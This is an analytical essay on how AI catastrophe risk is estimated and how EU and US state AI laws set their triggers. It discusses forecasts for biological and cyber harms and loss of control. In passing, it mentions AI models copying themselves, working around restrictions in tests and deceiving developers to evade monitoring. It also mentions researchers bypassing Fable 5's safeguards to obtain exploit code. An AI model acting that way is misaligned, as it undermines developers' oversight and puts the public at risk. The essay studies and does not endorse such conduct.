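In a 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Tegmark compared the idea to the approval of medicines. He wanted companies to measure the harms and benefits and persuade independent experts that the harms were small enough, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that an aircraft's many parts meet technical standards, not to prove that it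 will never crash. Tegmark agreed about the parts, but replied that the government still wants to know how many hours an aircraft flies between failures.

Both descriptions of aviation are fair, but Tegmark's comparison doesn't work for extinction. A drug company can measure side effects by giving a medicine to thousands of patients, but no comparable trial could measure how often a superintelligent system would cause extinction. Ball also worried that researchers must build at least large parts of such a system to learn whether it is safe. When the host asked for his p(doom), Ball said 0.01 percent. Tegmark's estimate, 90 percent, is 9,000 times higher. Ball later wrote that he had made his number up on the spot because he thought the concept unserious.

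Russell had made a more practical proposal to the US Senate in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023). He conceded that "safe" was too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement, but suggested that developers could at least prove that their systems would not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Regulators would remove from the market any system that did any of these things. He called these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety. It is very hard to prove in advance that a system will never do something, but investigators can often establish afterwards that it did, without estimating the chance of extinction.

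### Who has to prove what

Russell's statement rests on the principle that developers should show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. There is too little evidence to prove that the risk of extinction is either tiny or large, so in most cases the choice between these rules decides whether a developer can release an advanced system.

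Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low. They say they would examine those reasons just as closely if anyone used low estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, which they expect only in "some strange future world". But Russell has compared the executives' race to build AI to Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Unlike someone who plays Russian roulette alone, a company would be risking other people's lives.

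Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Claiming that a policy increases a risk means comparing the risk with and without the policy. Such a comparison can be more reliable than either estimate alone, as the nuclear regulators found with reactor designs, but it still needs a supporting argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor left to a later essay. The reader concluded only that unreliable forecasts are no reason to rule out restrictions, not that governments should impose them.

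Existing law places the burden of proof differently for different products. A company needs approval to sell a new medicine but not a new kitchen knife, mainly because a bad medicine can injure thousands of people before anyone notices. Extinction would be far worse and impossible to reverse, which supports Russell's position. But legislators also require approval for medicines because companies can run the trials, and requiring AI developers to pass a test would amount to a ban if none of them could pass it.

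### Belief and Plausibility

Two people can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts, and Lohn proposes a way to show this. He would have experts divide their view into a triplet, [C, N, I], whose parts add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The die with one star, two blanks and three hidden sides gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

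Belief is C, the strength of the evidence for the outcome. Plausibility is 1 − N, where N is the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn explains the difference with a witness, Mrs Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports an 80 percent Belief that he is guilty but no Belief that he is innocent, because she may have named the right man even if she is unreliable.

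Lohn calculates the ordinary probability by leaving ignorance out:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3. Two very different triplets can both give 25 percent:

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 / 1 = 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 / 0.004 = 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An expert with the first triplet thinks she knows everything relevant and that the outcome is a matter of chance. An expert with the second has almost no evidence, and what she has weighs three to one against catastrophe. The formula applies that ratio to everything she doesn't know. If she split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead, her probability of catastrophe would be 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50 percent.

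The sceptics and the worried group might even have the same Belief. Lohn shows that [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1 percent and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried group's 25 percent. If those were their real views, the two groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. We don't know whether they hold these views, because nobody asked them.

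This would probably help a legislator in a hearing. Lohn suggests that she keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. If the answers resemble the first triplet, more research would be a waste of money, and she has to decide whether to accept the gamble. If they resemble the second, almost everything remains to be learned, and research and monitoring are very valuable.

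Belief and Plausibility work less well as triggers. If a law restricted AI when Plausibility exceeded 10 percent, an expert with the second triplet would want restrictions until developers produced enough evidence of safety. If the law used Belief instead, she would oppose restrictions until somebody produced enough evidence of danger. Choosing between the two measures therefore means settling the same dispute over the burden of proof, with Russell on the side of Plausibility and Narayanan and Kapoor on the side of Belief.

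Officials would also have to combine the experts' answers. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying these values gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the two agreement values to sum to 1, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

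| The experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful if they have read the same papers. Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 percent sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1 percent. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined result is certainty that the patient has a tumour.

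Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their strange results are an important shortcoming. He also says that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' opinions about the strength of the evidence as they are of experts' probabilities. He aims to improve communication rather than accuracy, and the three numbers are useful for that. But they still come from the same experts, and no record shows whose numbers are right.

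### Policies for the whole range

Governments can avoid much of the problem with unstable estimates by choosing measures that don't depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better surveillance for new diseases would qualify, because it would catch natural outbreaks even if no AI ever helped anyone make a virus. Protecting hospitals and power stations from hackers would also qualify, because hackers already attack them.

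The weakness of this test is that it rules out any measure whose only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe. A homeowner who applied it to fire would never buy insurance, since insurance is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible. The reader who raised the problem of uncertainty suggested also requiring that policies do more good than harm if the risk is high.

Rough figures show where agreement would end. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a government values each life at $1 million (US agencies use more than $10 million), and a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is. The measure is worth up to $800 billion at the sceptics' 0.1 percent and up to $200 trillion at the worried group's 25 percent. Both groups should support a measure that costs $100 billion, but only the worried group should support a worldwide halt to training that costs $10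 trillion. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1 in a million would reject both measures, because each would be worth at most $800 million.

These sums count only people alive today. Some writers also count everyone who might ever be born, and then even a very small risk seems to justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they give up in this life. The sums also assume that a halt would reduce the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, a higher estimate makes a halt a worse idea.

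A legislature could still vote for the halt and say openly that it would rather waste $10 trillion than accept a risk that may be as high as 25 percent. Or it could pass the law now and have it take effect only if investigators confirmed a particular event, such as an AI model copying itself to outside computers without permission.

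## Whether estimates for a single kind of harm are more stable

Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds based on risk, which requires a probability for one kind of harm at a time, such as biological attack or cyberattack. These estimates ought to be more stable than aggregate ones because specialists have studied some of these harms for decades, some of the steps involved leave records, and forecasters usually look one to five years ahead instead of to 2100.

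### Biological risk

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2025 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The question covered accidents as well as attacks.

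The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

Both groups were also badly wrong about timing. Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' standard only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, imply a risk of 1.5 percent for 2028.

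Some months later, however, the institute put much the same question to 77 people, and the median was again 0.3 percent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes this second survey. The new question also counted epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage, which could only make the event more likely. Perhaps the forecasters hadn't heard about o3's result, or thought it mattered less than the first group had supposed.

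They may also have expected safeguards to work. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An official therefore needs to know which safeguards a forecaster assumed before using the forecast.

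### The spread behind 0.3 percent

A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. The middle half of the answers therefore spans a factor of 200.

The factor of nearly 400,000 among tournament estimates of extinction from AI covers the middle 90 percent of answers, while the factor of 200 for biology covers only the middle half. If answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90 percent is about 2.44 times as wide on that scale as the middle half. The equivalent spread for biology is then 200^2.44, or about 400,000. This conversion is rough, because the low answers trail off much further than the high ones, but it gives no reason to think that individuals agree more about epidemics than about extinction.

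If the legal limit were 0.1 percent, at least half of the forecasters would say the risk exceeded it, and at least a quarter would say it didn't.

New evidence brought the forecasters' estimates closer together, which hardly happened in the debates about extinction. They had predicted the results of a trial that tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work, and AI helped less than most of them expected. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range narrowed notably. Some of them may have been imitating others, since they had also seen one another's forecasts.

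Virologists did worst at predicting the trial, though a legislature might expect them to give the best forecasts. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of the novices with access to AI would complete the three main tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 percent, and the true figure was 5.2 percent. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

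Selecting the best forecasters changes the estimate less here than it did in the tournament. The top fifth of forecasters, ranked by how accurately they predicted the trial, put the risk of an epidemic at 0.18 percent, a little over half the median for all forecasters. In the tournament, selecting the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score lowered their estimate of extinction risk by more than 90 percent.

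The agreement between experts and generalists may not last. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The two groups were closest on natural pathogens, with medians of 1 and 0.85 percent, because the long historical record of natural pandemics gave both a starting point.

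Deliberate attacks have almost no such record. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be more than 10,000 times as deadly as all those attacks together.

Experience will also be slow to correct the estimates. A year without an epidemic only slightly favours a forecaster who said 0.3 percent over one who said 1.5 percent, because the first gave that outcome a 99.7 percent chance and the second gave it 98.5 percent. About 250 such years would be needed to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher one by 5 to 1.

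### A model of one kind of attacker

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, modelled the risk of individuals or groups of up to five people deliberately starting an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people. He estimated how many people have relevant training, what share of them could do the technical work without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic and how many people it would kill.

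He could reasonably estimate the number of trained people from university statistics. To estimate the share of them who would attempt mass murder, he had to rely on opinion surveys, records of past attacks and a good deal of judgement. He then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to put their own numbers into the model.

| Estimate | Annual risk without the new AI abilities | Annual risk with them |
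|---|---|---|
| Righetti, central estimate | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti, 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers, median 90% range | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

The central estimates are close, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before answering and may have stayed near his numbers. Individual reviewers differed much more, and for some inputs one person's entire range lay above another's.

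If the limit were 0.5 percent a year, the central estimates would put the risk below it without the new AI abilities and above it with them, which is how a threshold should work. But 0.5 percent lies inside all four ranges in the table, so neither Righetti nor a typical reviewer could be confident which side of the limit the risk was on, with or without those abilities.

The uncertainty also grows with each step of the estimate. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. Regulators care most about deaths, but a limit on expected deaths would depend on the least certain of the three estimates.

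Using a shared model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Righetti points out that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models, as have experts on laboratory accidents.

The estimates differ less on how much AI would multiply the risk. The risk rises about sevenfold in his model, sixfold in his reviewers' estimates and fivefold in the institute's first study. In the second survey, forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and their median estimate of the risk only about doubled. These multipliers need not match, because the studies assumed different AI abilities, but they all fall between about 2 and 7.

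This is good enough for some decisions. The experts estimated that safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. Since the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, the cut would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If both probabilities were ten times too high, it would still save at least 85. On that basis, a legislature could reasonably require DNA sellers to screen their orders, provided it thought AI was close to giving non-experts the ability in question. But the estimates vary too much for a legislature to use them to set the date a duty starts.

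### Nine models of cyberattack

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so cyber risk should be easier to measure than biological risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built at SaferAI, a research organisation. The attacks they cover range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets.

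Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. If 100 gangs each attack 50 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $500,000 of damage with each success, the total damage is $50 million a year.

If AI raises each of the four factors by a fifth, the damage roughly doubles, because 1.2^4 is about 2.1. If it doubles each factor, the damage rises 16-fold. Two analysts who disagree moderately about every factor can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of about eight.

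The researchers estimate the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The attacker must succeed at every step. For a baseline without AI, they use press reports, police and government data, security companies' figures and an expert's review.

Attacks are common, but records of them are sparse because attackers publish little, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and failed attacks leave few traces. Murray and colleagues found that sources gave very different values for the same statistic. They also had to use figures several years old in a field where criminals constantly change their methods.

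They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks come from two tests, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws. This step has to rest on expert opinion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an earlier paper on the approach, explains that the first risk models of this kind "must rely heavily on expert elicitation".

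Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal its data and demand payment. Each expert made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. This was too slow to repeat for every model, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts.

Both the people and the AI gave estimates for the ransomware model. Their estimates of the probability that each step would succeed differed by no more than 6 percent on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the factors were multiplied, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the AI's.

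The human answers had problems too. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer no matter how hard the tasks were. Some of the experts furthest from the group gave narrow ranges, though an expert who knows that her view is unusual should give a wide one.

The human estimates of total risk were also so skewed that the average lay above the 75th percentile. A few very bad possibilities would therefore be the main influence on a law that used the average, but would have little effect on one that used the median.

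In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised the risk. It lowered the risk in the models of espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder the attackers. They also tended to replace lopsided starting ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the averages even where they expected little change. An official who read the results as a forecast could conclude that AI protects large companies from ransomware, even though part of the drop came from how the simulated experts set their ranges.

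The largest increase was for fraudulent emails, although neither test measures skill at deceiving people. The researchers had to assume that an AI model's skill at technical tasks was a reasonable indicator of its skill at fraud.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, and the models are useful for that. Someone who thinks the ransomware estimate is too high can dispute the number of gangs or the size of the ransom. But a regulator who used the totals as triggers for action would get a different answer depending on whether people or the AI made the estimates.

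### Cybercrime losses

Financial losses are the best-measured part of the subject. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert made these forecasts of reported losses:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
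| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts also gave a one in four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion by 2031 if progress was rapid. That amount is only a third above the median, whereas the top quarter of forecasts for a human-caused epidemic started at more than three times the median.

Anyone can compare these forecasts, and a simple extrapolation of past losses, with the totals the FBI publishes. The first comparison will be possible within months. Losses slightly more than doubled in the three years to 2025. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach about $85 billion in 2031, which is more than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress.

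A law could easily refer to such a figure, but the figure would measure past losses rather than the probability of a catastrophe. The FBI counts only what victims report, and its total doesn't show how much of the crime involved AI. Many of the forecasters expected AI-assisted deception to cause much of the growth. A million extra frauds in one year could double the total, but that would be almost no evidence of how likely an attack is to shut down a country's electricity for a month.

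Analysts could try to extend the trend from common attacks to catastrophic ones, as titotal did with terrorism. They would face the same difficulty, because attacking a power grid requires different skills and motives from committing email fraud.

### Twenty-four risks at once

MIT's Delphi study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers far more kinds of harm than the biology and cyber research. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

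Assuming no new measures against AI risks, these are the average probabilities of catastrophe (over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm) within five years for the risks that the experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
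| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Individual experts' estimates were spread more widely, and they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Even so, the interval for false information includes values below 10 percent.

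MIT writes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action, which in effect makes the panel's averages a trigger. But Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in how the harm levels are defined could move individual risks across it.

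The researchers made one such change themselves when, after a pilot, they raised the scale's threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. Some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, so under the original threshold an expert could have called them catastrophic without forecasting anything.

The categories also overlap. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition is mostly a cause of disasters in the other categories, since a company in a hurry may release a model that does harm.

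The broad categories make it hard to compare the results with other studies. The institute's figure for a human-caused epidemic, 0.3 percent a year, comes to 1.5 percent over five years, and the higher figure of 1.5 percent a year comes to about 7 percent. The Delphi panel gave 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, even though its threshold for deaths was ten times higher. The panel may have been thinking mainly of cyberattacks that would cost $100 billion, or it may have been more worried about biology, but we can't tell which from one number for the whole category.

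### Adding up eighteen risks

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. What does that imply about the chance of at least one? If the 18 risks are independent and each has a 10 percent chance, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9^18, or 15 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

At the other extreme, the categories might overlap completely, with every catastrophe in a smaller category also counting as one from dangerous capabilities. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5 percent, the highest single figure. The same answers are therefore consistent with an overall risk of 21.5 percent or 85 percent, and a law with a 50 percent limit would apply in only one of these cases.

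Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall probability, and they caution against inferring that some catastrophe is likely, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The LEAP experts' answers also fit the lower figure better. They gave no more than a one in four chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, although the question they answered left out intangible harms.

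The expected number of categories with a catastrophe doesn't depend on how much the categories overlap. If each of 18 categories has at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, the expected number is at least 1.8, counting an event twice if it fits two categories. People could check this in a few years by counting deaths and financial losses, but they would probably still argue about whether false information had done civilisation-scale harm.

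### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Dividing the question into 24 parts may itself have raised the total. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in the 1990s that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. A description that lists specific ways an event could happen brings those ways to mind, and people then give each one some probability. When people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities therefore tend to add up to more than they would give the whole event.

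Someone might put her chance of missing a flight at 5 percent. If asked separately about heavy traffic, a long security queue, a lost passport and oversleeping, she might say 3, 3, 1 and 2 percent. Those add up to 9 percent, even though the list omits other causes, such as a flat tyre. The list reminded her of things that could go wrong but told her nothing new about her journey. She may have forgotten some of them the first time, so the higher figure isn't necessarily less accurate.

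The Delphi study's design made this effect likely. The experts judged each risk on its own, different people judged different risks, and nobody had to make the answers fit a total. For every risk, experts could also give points to five levels, one of which was "catastrophic", and people may be reluctant to leave a level empty.

The experts also rated the risks assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. They still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be at least 71 percent. But nobody asked the same experts for a single overall estimate, so we can't tell how much of that figure comes from splitting the question into separate risks.

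Splitting a category has the opposite effect on a law that sets a separate trigger for each harm. Suppose a panel gives 21 percent to weapons and cyberattacks together. Asked separately about biological weapons, other weapons and cyberattacks, it might give each 9 percent. The total would rise to 27 percent, but none of the three would meet a 10 percent trigger. Drafters could therefore switch the trigger on or off by merging or dividing categories, without any change in the danger.

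They could prevent this by first asking the panel for the total and then having it divide that total among the parts. But the total would be an aggregate estimate, with all the problems that led the legislature to ask about single harms.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their interests. It has never happened on a catastrophic scale. Saeri and colleagues contrast it with cybercrime, where estimates can be based partly on past cases. They report more disagreement about misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, where estimates are especially hard to calibrate because there is no base rate.

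The panel's average for AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, was about 17 percent over five years, or 9 percent with practical precautions. Those averages don't show how much individual estimates can differ, even for a single kind of harm. Carlsmith's six steps also estimated only this kind of harm, and his reviewers' highest answer was almost four million times the lowest.

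For people who worry most about AI, loss of control also makes up most of the aggregate estimate. For example, if Lifland answered only the narrower question about power-seeking AI, at least three-quarters of his estimate would remain, and so would most of what other people dispute in it.

The risk models for biology and cyberattack can't easily be adapted to AI systems taking power. Righetti could start by counting people with relevant degrees, and Murray and colleagues could start with known kinds of criminals and attacks. There is no comparable population of AI systems that have tried to take power. Much depends on whether future systems would be hard to build without a tendency to seek power, the step on which Carlsmith and Thorstad disagreed most.

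Developers can count smaller failures, such as a model that ignores an instruction or works around a restriction during a test. To use those counts to estimate the probability of a permanent loss of control, an analyst would have to know whether small failures lead to large ones. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about this when they argued over whether an early disaster would prompt governments to act.

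New evidence has also done less to settle this disagreement than the one about epidemics. After one laboratory trial, the range of forecasts about epidemics narrowed notably. In 2023, sceptical and worried participants found no near-term question about AI catastrophe that they expected to close more than about 5 percent of the gap between them once it was answered. A legislature mainly worried about loss of control therefore gains very little by asking for an estimate of that harm alone.

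## What AI laws use as triggers, and whether those can be measured

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and none sets a probability of catastrophe at which a duty begins. Lawmakers mostly chose triggers that someone can count or look up. The laws also require some judgements of risk, which developers are usually the first to make.

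| Trigger | Where lawmakers use it | Who first decides whether a case meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU, above 10^25 operations; California and New York, above 10^26 | The developer, from its own records |
| Annual revenue | California, New York and Illinois, above $500 million | The developer's accountants |
| Incidents | All four | The developer, after the event |
| Capability thresholds | The EU's Code of Practice and the state laws | The developer, which also sets the threshold |
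| "Foreseeable and material risk" | The state laws | The developer |

### Compute and revenue

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. The developer of a model in this category must evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

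California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes later fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers above the same revenue threshold.

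A developer can work out its training compute with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

The EU would presume that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but California's law wouldn't yet apply. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, California's law would apply too. Another engineer with the same records would calculate nearly the same total.

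Neither number measures danger. A company with revenue of $400 million could release a model as dangerous as a larger rival's and never have to publish a framework. The thresholds are meant to pick out a few developers for closer scrutiny, and a rough threshold that anyone can check may do that better than a more accurate one that can't be verified.

California's legislature seems to have wanted outsiders to be able to check whom and what its AI law covers. State officials must regularly consider whether to update the law's definitions, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the factors they must weigh. One is the "external verifiability" of whether the law covers a person or a model. The law has no such requirement for a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk.

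### Probability in words

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". Both words concern probability, but the law gives no number for either. It does list the kinds of harm that count. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, they are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the developer losing control of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York uses the same definition.

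In practice, the developer decides what counts as material. Its framework must define thresholds for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Large developers also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and normally send the state a summary every three months (Mayer Brown, 2025). No one outside the company has to rule on what is material unless the attorney general sues.

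A developer that put the risk at 0.1 percent and one that put it at 25 percent could therefore both comply, as long as each published its assessment and kept its promises. The law can work even though forecasters disagree, but how strictly it binds a developer depends partly on that developer's own opinion of the risk.

All three states ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois ban. A judge applying the ban would rarely have to decide what the actual risk was, because she could use the company's emails and test results to judge whether it believed what it published.

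Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run. But a company that makes more promises risks more violations, and penalties rise to $3 million after the first, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

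New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California usually gives them 15 days. Most of the incidents that trigger a report are matters of fact, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* includes one kind that is harder to establish. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the deception counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", so two engineers could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether to report it.

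The EU's law refers to probability more explicitly, defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Its Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each, but may use words or scores instead of numbers. They decide whether a risk is acceptable by sorting models into measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended.

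### The order to suspend two models

The US government's strongest action against an AI model so far did not involve any of these thresholds. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June the government ordered the company by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

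Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. The fullest account of what prompted the order therefore comes from Anthropic, the company it harmed.

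Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

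The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence services, such as China's or Russia's, will get hold of a product. The department decides what is unacceptable. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide on these grounds is unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

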